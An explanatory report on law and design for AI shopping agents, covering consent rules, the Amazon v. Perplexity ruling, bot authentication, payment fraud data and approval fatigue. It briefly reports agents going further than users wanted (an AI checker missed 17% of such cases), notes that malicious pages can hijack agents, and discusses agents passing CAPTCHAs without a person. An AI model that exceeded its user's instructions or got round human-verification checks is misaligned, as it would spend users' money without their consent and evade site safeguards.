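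Refusing consent is much simpler for an agent than giving it. A shop that needs consent for advertising cookies doesn't have it until somebody gives it, so when an agent presses "reject all", the shop still has no consent. An agent can therefore refuse for its user without reading the policy. iubenda recommends that shops assume they have no consent from an agent's visit for anything the order doesn't require, which is also the safest course for a shop that would have to prove consent later.

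The EU cookie rule may not apply to some agents that browse from a company's server. The rule protects information on the user's device, and it's unclear whether a rented browser in a data centre counts as the user's device. Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, notes that using an agent can reduce tracking, since websites may be unable to use cookies to profile the person using it.

### Choices that a browser sends automatically

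California already requires companies to respect a choice that software communicates. Its residents can opt out of having their personal data sold, or shared for targeted advertising. They can do this on each website, or they can turn on Global Privacy Control, a setting that makes the browser send a short signal with every request. A business covered by the law must treat the signal as a valid opt-out, even if the user has never heard of it.

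*Can we solve the cookie banner problem in the EU*, from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that at least 385,000 websites have implemented the signal and that Colorado and Connecticut are among the other states that have adopted it. California will require browsers to include an opt-out setting from 1 January 2027, according to iubenda's *Browser-level consent signals*. This requirement should also apply to companies that build agents into their own browsers.

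The signal needs no information about the website because it only communicates a refusal. California defines *consent* much as the GDPR does and states that accepting broad terms of use isn't consent. A Californian can therefore use software to refuse every website in advance, but no matching signal exists for giving consent.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU data laws. A new Article 88b of the GDPR would have let people give or refuse consent through automated signals and required websites to respect them. Large browser makers would have had four years to offer the signals.

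EDPB and EDPS (2026), the EU's two data protection bodies, supported such signals as a remedy for the spread of cookie banners. BEUC (2026), a European consumer organisation, also supported them, as one of the few parts of the package that simplified life for consumers. *Questions for the Digital Omnibus*, a submission in the German parliament's lobby register, asked how a central browser setting could provide the "specific" and "informed" consent that the GDPR requires. This objection is serious for a signal that accepts tracking everywhere but weak for one that refuses it.

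Governments in the Council of the EU nevertheless removed the whole article from their draft in June 2026. PPC Land's *EU Council drops cookie signal after Google lobbying* describes intense industry lobbying. The privacy group noyb criticised Germany and France for obstructing a simplification after they had called for less red tape. The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October without the signal.

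Under that position, most cookies would still need consent, with clearer exceptions for purposes such as a website's own anonymous visitor statistics. Cornelißen (2026), in *Daten-Omnibus*, explains that people could refuse with one click, and a website would then have to wait at least four months before asking again for the same purpose. The Commission had proposed six months. None of this is law. Rijo (2026), in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*, reports that negotiations can't start until Parliament has its own position, which Cornelißen expects in February 2027. Parliament could still restore the signal, but for now an agent in Europe has to deal with each banner separately.

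### The order button and what comes before it

Directly before a consumer orders, an EU shop must prominently show the main features of the product, the total price, how long the contract lasts, and the minimum period for which the consumer must pay. The shop must also give further details, such as its address and the right to withdraw, before the contract is made.

The Court of Justice is strict about the order button, whose label must state the obligation to pay. In *Fuhrmann-2* (2022), a hotel guest pressed a button labelled "complete booking", and the court held that only the words on the button count, not the rest of the page. This helps people who use agents, because the test depends on the label, not on what anyone understood. A shop presumably couldn't hold a customer to an order made with a badly labelled button by arguing that the agent had read the whole page.

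If the label is right, the rule protects an absent user less. The agent receives all four facts but may pass none of them on to the user. A shop can argue that displaying the page was enough, and that a consumer who sends software to read it has chosen to be informed that way. The user could reply that the directive requires the shop to make the *consumer* aware, and that nobody told them anything. The shop's argument seems stronger for ordinary purchases, since the shop often can't tell who is reading and couldn't reach the sleeping user anyway.

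Lawmakers introduced the button mainly to stop websites from presenting paid services as free. The shoe buyer knows that shoes cost money and has set a limit, so they lose little by missing the warning. The warning matters much more if the user asks for a free training plan and the agent signs up for one that costs €15 a month after the first week. Patel (2026), in *Contracting By Agent*, describes a similar US case in which a household agent buys a replacement product whose terms turn the purchase into a subscription.

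EU law also gives consumers time to reconsider after a purchase. The shop must confirm the contract in a form the consumer can keep, such as an email, by the time it delivers the goods. Since June 2026, online sellers have also had to offer a withdrawal function on their websites. A user whose agent ordered the wrong shoes can use this function to cancel the purchase within the usual fourteen days.

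An agent can give up this protection, though. Consumers lose the right to withdraw from buying a download if they expressly agree that it can start immediately and acknowledge that they will lose that right. An agent buying a digital running plan would probably tick that box to get the file. The user would then have missed the warning before the purchase and lost the chance to undo it.

### Showing that a consumer can open a document

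In the US, E-SIGN sets a consent procedure for companies that want to give consumers information electronically when another law requires it in writing. Buying shoes doesn't normally trigger this procedure, but opening a store credit card at the checkout does, because federal law requires written information about the cost of the credit.

Before consenting, the consumer must receive a clear statement of any right to get the documents on paper, how to withdraw consent and what that would cost, which documents the consent covers, and what hardware and software they need. They must then consent electronically in a way that "reasonably demonstrates" that they can open documents in the format the company will use. For example, a bank might send a PDF containing a code and ask the customer to type the code into a form.

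An agent can open the PDF and copy the code, but that only proves that the agent can read PDFs. The customer may have an old phone that can't, or may not know that the documents exist. Everybody needs software to read a PDF, and an agent can serve as that software if it shows the documents to its user or explains them. It doesn't serve that purpose if it just files them away, since Congress wanted to make sure that people who gave up paper could still read what they were entitled to receive.

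Under E-SIGN, a failed test doesn't by itself invalidate the contract, so the customer would still have the credit card. But the company may not have met its duty to provide the information in writing, which gives it a reason to ask for the customer in person.

### Who agreed to the website's terms?

Most online purchases in the US also come with terms of use, which often require disputes to go to private arbitration. As Proskauer points out, E-SIGN and UETA leave the rules on forming an agreement to ordinary contract law.

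If a website's user didn't actually know the terms, courts generally look for reasonably conspicuous notice of them and an action that clearly shows agreement. A box beside "I agree to the terms" is usually enough, but a link at the bottom of the page usually isn't. In *Specht v. Netscape* (2002), an appeals court refused to enforce an arbitration clause against people who had downloaded free software without scrolling down to the licence terms. In *Berman v. Freedom Financial* (2022), another appeals court rejected a notice in tiny grey print above a button marked "continue".

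These cases depend on what a reasonable person would notice on a screen. An agent that reads the page's code can read grey print as easily as black, so a shop could argue that no notice is too small for it. If courts accepted this, using an agent would bind people to terms they could have escaped by visiting the site themselves. It would be better to keep the human standard, which shops already have to meet for their other customers.

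*Register.com v. Verio* (2004) shows that using software to act doesn't protect someone from terms they know about. Verio's program collected data from Register.com's database every day, and each response came with terms restricting use of the data. An appeals court held Verio to those terms because the company admitted knowing them. A person who sends an agent to an unfamiliar shop doesn't know its terms, so to enforce them the shop would have to rely on what the agent saw.

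Patel, a lawyer at the US firm FBT Gibbons, thinks users in this position have a stronger argument than usual that unfair terms are unconscionable. Courts tend to reject such arguments because the customer could have read the terms before clicking, but here the customer was never on the page. Patel still expects judges to be reluctant to strike down standard terms, and the shop can reply that the user chose to stay away. American law has also never required people to read what they sign, only that they have a fair opportunity to do so. An agent that saves the terms and sends them to its user would provide that opportunity, although only after the purchase. Patel advises companies to keep a dated copy of the terms the agent accepted and to record separately what the user instructed and what the agent inferred.

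### Preferences and pauses

Some consent records a preference that the person already has. Someone who never wants advertising cookies learns nothing from another banner, and letting software answer makes their choice more effective. California's signal relies on this. So does the four-month wait in the Council's text, which is based on the assumption that someone who refused in October still wants to refuse in December. Preferences can change, so an agent should periodically show its user what it has accepted and refused.

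Other consent requests are meant to interrupt people with information that might change their minds, such as the warning about a monthly fee, the box that gives up the right to withdraw and the request for medical details. A setting chosen in advance can replace these requests only if the user already knew the relevant facts when choosing it. If a user has compared two training plans and told the agent to subscribe to the cheaper one, little is lost when the agent presses the button. But a user who asked for a free plan needs to hear about the €15 monthly fee before the agent subscribes.

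A sensible agent would therefore act on the user's settled preferences and ask only about facts that are new to the user. It would ask far less often than today's websites do, so people should be more likely to read its questions. Developers would have to teach it to recognise when to ask. The EU's order button makes one such moment easy to find, because software as well as people can recognise from its standard wording that money is due. An agent could stop there and ask whenever its user hasn't already approved the expense.

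## Anti-bot terms and computer-access law

An agent can stop at the order button and ask its user only if the shop lets it get that far. Many websites try to keep automated visitors out with terms of use, tests meant to tell people from programs and, in the US, a federal law against hacking. These defences are older than shopping agents, and their designers were mostly thinking of hostile software, such as programs that buy up concert tickets. They gave little thought to software sent by a paying customer.

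### How a website asks for a human

A website's easiest defence against bots is its terms of use. Amazon's terms have long withheld permission for "data mining, robots, or similar data gathering and extraction tools", a phrase that fits a price-scraping program better than an agent buying one pair of shoes. eBay's user agreement is more explicit. Since a February 2026 revision, it has listed "buy-for-me agents" among the automated tools that need eBay's permission, along with any process that tries to place orders "without human review". An agent that fills a basket and waits for its user to approve the order would meet this requirement for human involvement, but eBay's general ban on automated access would still apply.

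Human-verification tests, or CAPTCHAs, check for a person at the time of the visit. Some set a task that people should find easier than software does, such as picking out the pictures that contain a bus. Others set no task and estimate from the visitor's browser and behaviour how likely it is that a person is there. In both cases, the result is only evidence that a person is present. A fraudster can pass, and a blind customer may fail a picture test. An agent acting for an honest customer ought to stop and ask the customer to take over. Operator, a browsing agent that OpenAI released in January 2025, asked its user to do this, so an overnight purchase would have to wait until morning.

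Sites have good reasons to prefer human visitors. Criminals use programs to test thousands of stolen card numbers and passwords, and scalpers use them to buy up tickets before fans can. Automated traffic can also slow a site down and raise its costs. Most of these harms depend on volume, though, and an agent buying one pair of shoes may load no more pages than its user would. Security is a better objection to a single agent, because a malicious page may be able to take control of the agent while it is working inside a customer's account.

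Advertising is another reason. Amazon has argued that AI traffic forces it to filter out fraudulent ad views before it charges advertisers, according to EMARKETER's *AI shopping agents may be harder to shut out of ecommerce sites*. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) reports that Perplexity, the AI company Amazon sued over its shopping agent, replied that Amazon wants to suppress a rival product that undermines Amazon's advertising and upselling.

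Defenders of AI agents say customers may choose how to use their own accounts. Nobody has to look at the adverts in a shop, and a browser that fills in a saved address is also software acting for a customer. But accounts come with conditions, and a shop may have legitimate reasons to refuse a kind of software that the customer likes. *Amazon v. Perplexity* is the first case in which a US federal appeals court has dealt with this conflict.

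### How Comet shops on Amazon

Perplexity released its web browser, Comet, in 2025. It runs on the user's own computer, as Chrome does, and includes an optional agent, the Assistant. The facts below come from the appeals court's opinion, by Judge Milan D. Smith (2026), in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*. When a user asks the Assistant to find something on Amazon:

1. The browser on the user's computer requests a page from Amazon and displays it.
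2. The Assistant takes a screenshot and sends it to Perplexity's servers.
3. Those servers send back instructions on how to navigate the site.
4. The Assistant follows the instructions in the browser, which requests the next page from Amazon.

Perplexity's servers therefore direct the visit without exchanging any data with Amazon's servers themselves.

Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive before the launch that Perplexity's AI products were not allowed in Amazon's store, and told the company again afterwards. The two companies argued mostly about identification. A browser normally sends each website a "user-agent string", a short text describing the software. Perplexity chose not to use this string to show when the Assistant was active, so Amazon could not easily block the Assistant without also blocking the same customer's ordinary browsing. The companies dispute whether Perplexity knowingly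 altered the string after Amazon had managed to block the Assistant once.

Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) and a similar Californian law. The CFAA dates from the 1980s and is mainly a criminal statute, but it also lets victims sue. Amazon had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation, or beyond what it was authorised to do, and obtained information from it. Amazon also had to show losses of at least $5,000 within a year.

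### The injunction and *Power Ventures*

On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney, in the federal trial court in San Francisco, granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, an order that applies while a case is pending. She had called the decision close. According to Jones Day, she barred Perplexity from using AI agents to access Amazon's systems and ordered it to destroy the Amazon data its agents had obtained.

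Jones Day also reports that she relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016). Power Ventures ran a website that showed a person's contacts from several social networks on one page. With its users' permission, it caused messages to be sent to their Facebook friends. Facebook sent a letter telling it to stop, but it continued. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, held Power Ventures liable under the CFAA because its users' permission was no longer enough once Facebook had refused. The court compared the company to a man who borrows a friend's key to a safe deposit box and is banned from the bank for bringing a shotgun. Having the key does not entitle him to go back in.

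Judge Chesney applied much the same reasoning. She found strong evidence that Perplexity entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon". She counted as loss the hours Amazon's staff had spent building tools to detect and block Comet.

The order never had any practical effect because the Ninth Circuit paused it in the week it was due to start (Bloomberg Law, *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now*, 17 March 2026). At the appeal hearing in June, Judge Eric Tung said that the user could be seen as "giving the key to Perplexity", which then enters Amazon's computers. According to Stockopedia, he added that much of the case depended on finding the proper analogy.

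### Why the appeals court held that the user accesses Amazon

On 4 August 2026 the three judges cancelled the injunction. They thought Amazon was unlikely to prove that Perplexity had accessed its computers, so they did not need to decide whether anyone had authorised the access.

The CFAA punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer, and the court read "whoever" to mean a person or a company. Judge Smith wrote that the Assistant, however advanced, "is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". So only Perplexity or the user could have accessed Amazon's site.

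To choose between them, the court used the Supreme Court's definition of access in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), which is entering a computer system or part of one. The user's browser entered Amazon's system. Perplexity received pictures of the user's screen and sent back instructions, which the court did not consider entry. For its account of the technology, the court relied on EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), which the digital rights group filed with Mozilla and others in support of Perplexity.

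The judges distinguished *Power Ventures* because the court there had assumed access without discussing it. They also invoked the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve real ambiguity in a criminal statute in favour of the defendant. If Perplexity were committing a crime, its users might be guilty of helping it, and the judges doubted that Congress had meant to make criminals of people who shop with an AI browser.

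The concern for users is a good reason for caution, and it fits a law written against hackers. The court's treatment of the California claim is less convincing. California's law also covers a person who *causes* a computer to be accessed, and a company whose servers choose each click arguably does that. The court acknowledges that the state's definition of access may be broader, but it reaches the same conclusion in a few lines, without explaining why the company's instructions do not cause the access.

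The result also depends heavily on where the software runs. Suppose the shoe buyer uses an agent that operates a browser in its maker's data centre, as many agents do. The user's instruction and the order the shop receives are the same, but the company's own machine now contacts the shop, so the company looks much more like the party accessing the shop's computers. The law firm Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) therefore advises agent companies to avoid direct connections between their own systems and the websites their tools visit. But an agent that works overnight is easier to run in a data centre, since the user's laptop may be closed.

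### What the ruling left open

The opinion covers one product and rests on evidence from an early stage of the case. It leaves open whether a company with more control over its agent might itself be accessing the site. The ruling would be harder to apply to an agent that decides for itself when to visit a shop than to one that waits for a request.

ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026) notes that the court also didn't decide whether Perplexity acted without authorisation or whether Amazon's costs count as loss under the Act. If a later court finds that an agent company does access a website, *Power Ventures* will still be binding in the western states, and a letter telling the company to stop may override every user's permission. A court could limit that result by treating the agent's permission as part of the user's own as long as the agent does only what the user asked.

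If users are the ones who access the site, the site may have claims against them. McCarthy (2026) welcomes the decision in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, but the law professor Eric Goldman, in a comment on the post, asks what it means for Perplexity's users. He recalls a 2007 case that Ticketmaster won against RMG, whose software let ticket brokers grab scarce seats. If the user is always the one who acts, perhaps Ticketmaster should have sued the brokers instead. Goldman suggests reconciling the cases by looking closely at how much the software company helps, although he expects this to produce inconsistent results and high legal costs.

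### What has happened since August

On 18 August, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case, according to FindLaw. On 10 September, the court rejected Amazon's latest attempt to stop Perplexity, MediaPost reported, and the case continued in the trial court.

Amazon then changed its approach and began blocking Muse, Meta's agent, on Sunday 20 September, after Meta had declined to remove Amazon from the service. Muse users saw a notice that access by an unauthorised AI agent "violates Amazon's Conditions of Use, to which our customers have agreed". According to *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026), Amazon objects that Muse doesn't identify itself, appears to store customers' credentials and bypasses personalised shopping pages. Meta had said at the launch that Muse can use passwords without seeing them.

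An Amazon spokesperson compared shopping agents to food delivery apps, saying the apps should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. The comparison only partly fits, because a delivery app advertises the restaurant's food to the public and takes orders in its own name, while Muse uses an existing customer's account. Amazon also competes with Muse, since it launched its own AI agents in 2025.

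The day after the block began, Amazon filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of misleading the Ninth Circuit. According to Constantin, Amazon alleges that Perplexity told the court something "its own servers contradicted". He notes that the block and the complaint both rely on contract law rather than hacking law. If Amazon could show that Perplexity's servers had contacted Amazon's directly, it would also undercut the main reason for the August ruling.

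### Breach of contract and other claims

The Ninth Circuit said in a footnote that its decision doesn't stop Amazon from regulating access through its terms of service. The law firm Pearl Cohen expects contract to become the main area of dispute.

A company can defeat a CFAA claim and still be liable for breach of contract. In *hiQ v. LinkedIn* (2022), the Ninth Circuit held that collecting publicly available LinkedIn profiles was not access without authorisation. The trial court later found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement by collecting the data and using fake profiles. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), hiQ ended the case by accepting a $500,000 judgment against it and a permanent ban.

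A contract claim over a shopping agent needs a defendant who agreed to the terms. Amazon's customers have generally agreed to them because they hold accounts, provided the terms are binding. Suing customers would be expensive and unpopular, so the realistic sanction is to block the agent or close the account. A customer who loses an account may also lose an order history and a library of e-books, which makes the threat of closure effective even without a lawsuit.

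The agent company may not have agreed to the shop's terms. A shop could still accuse it of tortious interference, arguing that it deliberately leads customers to break their contracts. Wilson Sonsini lists this claim among those still available. The company would answer that customers decide where to send their agents. The terms also may not cover every visit. In *Meta v. Bright Data* (2024), a federal court in California held that Facebook's and Instagram's terms did not prohibit collecting public data while logged out. It is harder to apply a shop's terms to an agent that compares prices without logging in than to one that buys from the user's account.

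A website's owner could also sue for trespass to chattels, an old claim for interfering with someone's property. In 2000 eBay used it to stop Bidder's Edge, whose program searched eBay's auctions about 100,000 times a day. Three years later, in *Intel v. Hamidi*, California's Supreme Court required harm, or a threat of harm, to the computer system itself. A million agents that each check a price every minute might cause such harm, but one agent buying shoes does not.

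US copyright law also forbids bypassing technical measures that protect copyrighted works. The judge in the RMG case thought Ticketmaster's human-verification test probably qualified, since it controlled access to copyrighted web pages. Sites may therefore have a claim against software that passes such a test without a person, even if the software then does something harmless.

### Buying tickets

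Congress has passed a specific law for ticket sales, the Better Online Ticket Sales (BOTS) Act of 2016. It covers concerts, sport and other public events at venues that hold more than 200 people. The Act forbids anyone to circumvent a security measure or other technical control that a ticket seller uses to enforce its posted purchase limits or its rules on the order in which people buy. It also forbids anyone who took part in the circumvention, or should have known about it, to sell tickets obtained this way.

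Despite its name, the Act does not ban bots. A broker can break it by hand, by using twenty invented accounts to evade a four-ticket limit, while a user whose agent buys two tickets through the normal queue does not break it. But the Act has no exception for personal use, so if the queue includes a human-verification test and the agent gets past it alone, the purchase could be illegal even if the user only wanted to attend the concert. The safe course is for the agent to have its user complete the test.

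The Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general enforce the Act, and ticket sellers cannot sue under it. The Commission brought its first cases in January 2021, against three New York brokers that it accused of using automated software and concealed identities to buy tens of thousands of tickets. The brokers settled for a total of $3.7 million. The Act's narrow approach suits agents better than a general ban on automation, because it defines the offence by the harm to other buyers and leaves customers free to use software.

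### Europe and the UK

The EU's 2013 directive on attacks against information systems requires member states to punish unauthorised access where someone infringes a security measure, but its preamble says that breaking terms of service should not by itself lead to criminal liability. The UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 has no such qualification. Under the Act, access is unauthorised if the person knows they lack the consent of whoever is entitled to control access, so a site's clear refusal could matter more in the UK.

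Contract law is again more useful. In *Ryanair v. PR Aviation* (2015), the EU's Court of Justice allowed an airline to restrict the use of its flight data through its terms, even if copyright and database law did not protect the data. A shop would still need to show that the agent's user or maker had agreed to its terms, and consumers could challenge an unfair term.

EU law also prohibits traders from reselling tickets to consumers if they acquired them by using automated means to get around purchase limits or similar rules. In the UK, 2018 regulations make it an offence to use software, for financial gain, to buy more tickets than the maximum allowed. Neither rule applies to a fan whose agent buys one seat.

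### Asking the agent who it is

A shop that wants to keep out fraudsters doesn't necessarily need a human visitor. It may be enough to know which agent is visiting and which company will answer for it. A user-agent string is poor evidence of this, because any program can copy the text. Web Bot Auth, drafted by engineers at Cloudflare and Google and taken up in 2025 by the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes internet standards, adds a cryptographic signature to the agent's requests. A visit has four steps:

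1. **Key.** The agent company creates a pair of keys. It keeps the secret key and publishes the other at a fixed address on its own website.
2. **Signature.** Before the agent requests a page, its software signs a short text containing the shop's domain name, the current time, an expiry time and an identifier for the key. It attaches the signature and the address where the shop can find the public key.
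3. **Registry.** The shop, or a security firm that screens its traffic, obtains the public key. It can go straight to the company's address or consult a list of agents that someone has already vetted.
4. **Check.** The shop's software tests whether the signature matches the public key and the text, and whether it has expired. The shop then applies its own policy, for example by letting the agent browse but not buy.

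Suppose the shoe buyer's agent signs a request at 3.00 a.m. that names the shop and expires at 3.05. A thief who copies the request cannot use it at another shop or after it expires. The signed text can also include a random number that the shop accepts only once, which stops the thief from reusing the request at the same shop before 3.05.

Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, published with Cloudflare in October 2025, applies the same method to shopping. Visa vets the agents and keeps their public keys in its own directory, so a shop can check there instead of judging each company itself. The signature also covers the page's address and a label showing whether the agent is there to browse or pay. The agent can also attach signed data that helps the shop recognise a returning customer, together with payment details.

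A valid signature proves that whoever holds the agent company's secret key sent the request. It gives the shop a company to complain to and lets the shop recognise the same agent next time. Because the signature comes from the company, not the user, it isn't evidence that the user set a €100 limit or wanted running shoes. Showing that requires a separate record, such as the signed spending limits that payment networks use.

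| What a shop may want to know | Human-verification test | Signed request |
|---|---|---|
| Is a person there now? | Some evidence | No evidence |
| Which company runs the software? | No evidence | Yes, if the secret key is safe |
| Is the visitor there to browse or to pay? | No evidence | Under Visa's protocol, the agent's own label |
| What did the user permit? | No evidence | No evidence |
| Has a malicious page taken over the agent? | No evidence | No evidence |

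The method works best for agents in a data centre, where the company can guard the key. A browser like Comet runs on its users' computers, and a key included in every copy would not stay secret for long. Perplexity could keep the key on its servers and sign each request there, but this would give its servers a larger part in each visit and might weaken its argument that only the user enters Amazon. The design that protected the company in court therefore makes it harder to prove who the agent is.

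Signatures also do not force a shop to admit an agent. Amazon wanted the Assistant to identify itself partly so that Amazon could block it, and a company that expects its agent to be blocked has little reason to identify it. Companies have more reason to identify their agents when a shop offers something in return, such as fewer human-verification tests or access to the checkout.

### Who decides which agents get in

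The main worry about registries is that a few large firms could decide which agents may operate. Web Bot Auth is open in principle, since anyone with a website can publish a key without permission. But a small shop can't judge an agent by the signature of a company it doesn't know, and will probably follow its security provider's default setting. Cloudflare says it serves about a fifth of all websites, so its list of accepted agents could matter more than any court ruling. Visa controls admission to its own directory, and Birch reported that Mastercard lets only registered agents transact.

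These firms have good reasons to vet agents, since a shop can't investigate thousands of agent makers and a list that admitted everyone would be useless against fraud. But vetting costs money, and large companies find it easier to pass. A student who runs a free agent at home may not have a company to register, even if the agent makes only one careful purchase a month. The firms that keep the lists may also sell services to agent makers or offer their own agents, which would give them a reason to delay a rival's application.

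The risk would be lower if list operators published their admission criteria, explained each refusal and allowed appeals, and if shops accepted more than one list. Agents that run on a user's own computer need a different solution. A bank or identity service that already knows the user could confirm to the shop that a real customer is behind the agent, without naming the customer. The shop would then know that someone is accountable for the visit, whatever software the customer uses.

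## Whether requiring a person's approval protects people

Requiring a person to approve a payment can protect them from impostors and from bad decisions, including their agent's. There is fairly good evidence that approval stops impostors, but much less that it stops bad decisions.

### Fraud with and without authentication

Payment firms in the European Economic Area (EEA), which is the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, report fraud to their national authorities, and the EBA and the European Central Bank (ECB) analyse the figures together. Their latest report, the *2025 Report on Payment Fraud* (2025), covers 2022 to 2024. Fraud reached €4.2 billion in 2024, 17% more than in 2023 but only about 0.002% of the value of all payments.

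Card payments with strong customer authentication (SCA) had less fraud than those without it. When the seller's payment provider was in the EEA, the fraud rate was twice as high without SCA. When the provider was outside the EEA, the rate without SCA was three times as high by value and four times as high by number of payments.

By contrast, bank transfers with strong customer authentication (SCA) had more fraud than those without it. The European Banking Authority and the European Central Bank don't take this as a sign that SCA fails, because many of the transfers without it go between a customer's own accounts or through secure corporate systems, and criminals have little interest in either.

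The same problem affects the card figures. In an experiment, banks would apply SCA to some payments at random and compare them with the rest. In practice they do almost the reverse, because they skip SCA for the payments they consider safest. France publishes figures that make this visible, in OSMP's *Rapport annuel 2025* (2026), from the country's payment security observatory. They give the share of spending lost to fraud in domestic online card payments in 2025:

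| | With SCA | Without SCA |
|---|---|---|
| Through 3-D Secure | 0.06% | 0.03% |
| Outside 3-D Secure | 0.05% | 0.13% |

In the first row, payments without SCA had half as much fraud as payments with it. These payments still went through 3-D Secure, so the card issuer had data about the purchase. OSMP concludes that the exemptions pick out low-risk payments well. In the second row, 58% of the payments without SCA were merchant-initiated, such as subscriptions. OSMP suspects that a good part of the fraud reported on merchant-initiated payments comes from customers who dispute a subscription they did take out, so the 0.13% may overstate how much thieves stole.

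The fraud rate on online payments with French cards has halved since 2020 as SCA became normal, which is some further evidence that SCA protects people, though banks also improved their fraud detection over that period. The fraud rate for phone wallets fell by 43% in 2025, which OSMP attributes to banks consistently applying SCA when a customer adds a card to the wallet. Connecting a card to an AI agent is much the same step, so a strong check at that point probably does a lot to keep impostors out.

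### When the right person approves the wrong payment

SCA protects people much less when a criminal persuades the account holder to pay, for example by phoning and pretending to be from the bank's fraud team. The EBA and ECB call this manipulation of the payer. Its share of the value of fraudulent bank transfers rose from 65% in 2023 to 74% in 2024. Total transfer fraud also grew by 24% to €2.5 billion, so fraud by manipulation rose from roughly €1.3 billion to €1.85 billion.

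Manipulation accounted for only about 9% of the value of remote card fraud. Card fraudsters can still look for payments that don't need SCA, such as purchases from shops outside the EEA, so they have less need to manipulate their victims.

In France, manipulation fraud rose from €384 million in 2024 to €516 million in 2025, when it made up 41.6% of all payment fraud. These figures are rough because OSMP, the French payment security observatory, counts all fraudulent card payments that had strong customer authentication (SCA) and all fraudulent transfers from online banking, including some where criminals stole a customer's login and the customer approved nothing.

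An approval that fails to prevent fraud can also make it harder for the customer to get a refund. Customers bore about 85% of the losses from transfer fraud in 2024, compared with 38% for card fraud. The EBA and ECB suggest that some banks may be treating every payment made with strong customer authentication (SCA) as authorised, which would leave the customer without a refund. EBA (2025) summarises the findings by saying that SCA still works against the types of fraud it was designed for, but that manipulation will require new approaches.

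The figures show that many people will complete an SCA check for a payment that harms them. Approval screens may also prevent some bad payments that the figures miss, because someone who reads "€2,000 to an unknown account" and hangs up on the caller doesn't appear in fraud statistics.

### Purchases that fail at the check

Requiring approval also stops purchases that people want to make. Forter, which sells fraud prevention, examined UK payments about eight months after the country fully introduced SCA. According to The Paypers' *PSD2 in the UK*, customers completed 79% of the payments that went through SCA with 3-D Secure. They abandoned 8% and entered wrong details in 11%, and technical faults stopped the other 2%.

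The consultancy CMSPI had earlier estimated a higher average failure rate in the EU, 26%, and €82 billion in lost online sales, according to Payments Industry Intelligence's *SCA*. CMSPI counted payments that banks had challenged because of SCA, according to The Paypers' *CMSPI releases SCA economic impact assessment August 2021 analysis*. Many customers were new to the checks at the time.

Both figures probably exaggerate the cost. Some people who entered wrong details were presumably thieves, and some shoppers who gave up will have bought the same thing later or elsewhere. Online payments also failed before SCA, and CMSPI itself estimated that wrongly declined payments were already costing European retailers over €20 billion a year. Independent research is scarce, as Ardizzi noted in *Innovation in Customer Authentication Methods, Card-Based Internet Payments and User Experience* (2017),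 when the EU was preparing its rules.

People get better at completing the checks. The payments company Stripe found that French issuers challenge cardholders twice as often as issuers in other markets, yet French customers usually pass. Stripe's *The conversion paradox* links this to France's early adoption of cards with a chip and PIN, which made authentication familiar. This is good for shops but less clearly good for customers, because someone who has learned to approve payments quickly may also have stopped reading them.

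### What people do when software keeps asking

The best data on how people respond to an AI agent's requests for permission come from programming. Anthropic's Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software, asks for permission by default before many of its actions. In *Claude Code auto mode* (2026), Anthropic reported that users approve 93% of these requests.

The 93% approval rate is hard to interpret on its own, because a perfectly careful user would also approve 93% of requests if that many were sensible. To measure protection, one would need to know how many *harmful* requests people approved. Anthropic was nonetheless worried that people stop paying attention, and built a mode in which another AI model checks actions in the user's place. In a test on 52 real cases where the agent had gone further than its user wanted, the checker missed 17%.

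Another Anthropic study, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), found that newer users auto-approved all of Claude Code's actions in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it for around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for beginners. They seem to watch the work and step in when something looks wrong, instead of approving each step. That wouldn't protect a shopper who is asleep when an agent makes a purchase. The study doesn't prove that experience changed anyone's habits, since people who trusted the agent from the start may have been more likely to keep using it.

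Research on browser warnings suggests that people ignore some requests more readily than others. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) analysed over 25 million warnings in Chrome and Firefox. Users clicked past 70% of Chrome's warnings about insecure connections, but only about a third of Firefox's equivalent warnings and at most a quarter of either browser's warnings about malware and phishing. People may have learned to dismiss the connection warnings because many were false alarms. If an AI agent asks for approval of every harmless purchase, its user may similarly learn to approve requests without checking them.

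The design of a request also affects whether people approve it. *Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (Nouwens et al., 2020) found, in an experiment with 40 people, that removing the "reject all" button from the first screen of a cookie banner raised consent by 22 to 23 percentage points. *(Un)informed Consent* (Utz et al., 2019), which tested banners on more than 80,000 visitors to a German website, also found that nudging had a large effect. A company that earns a commission on each purchase could use the same methods in its agent's approval screen.

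### How well agents shop unsupervised

The value of a person's approval also depends on how often the agent would otherwise buy the wrong thing. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft paper, studied this in a simulated market. In the larger version, 100 AI agents shopped for customers and 300 represented businesses, either Mexican restaurants or building contractors. Each customer wanted particular items and features, such as a certain dish and outdoor seating. The shopping agent had to search, ask businesses for details and pay, without checking with its customer.

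The researchers scored each purchase as follows:

utility = value × fit − price

The value was twice the average price of the items the customer wanted. Fit was 1 if the purchase met every requirement and 0 otherwise. Suppose the items cost $20 on average, so getting them is worth $40 to the customer. Buying them for $18 scores 40 − 18 = $22. Paying $18 at a restaurant without the required outdoor seating scores −$18, as if the meal were worthless. The experiment had no refunds, so it measured what happens when nobody corrects a mistake before or after the payment.

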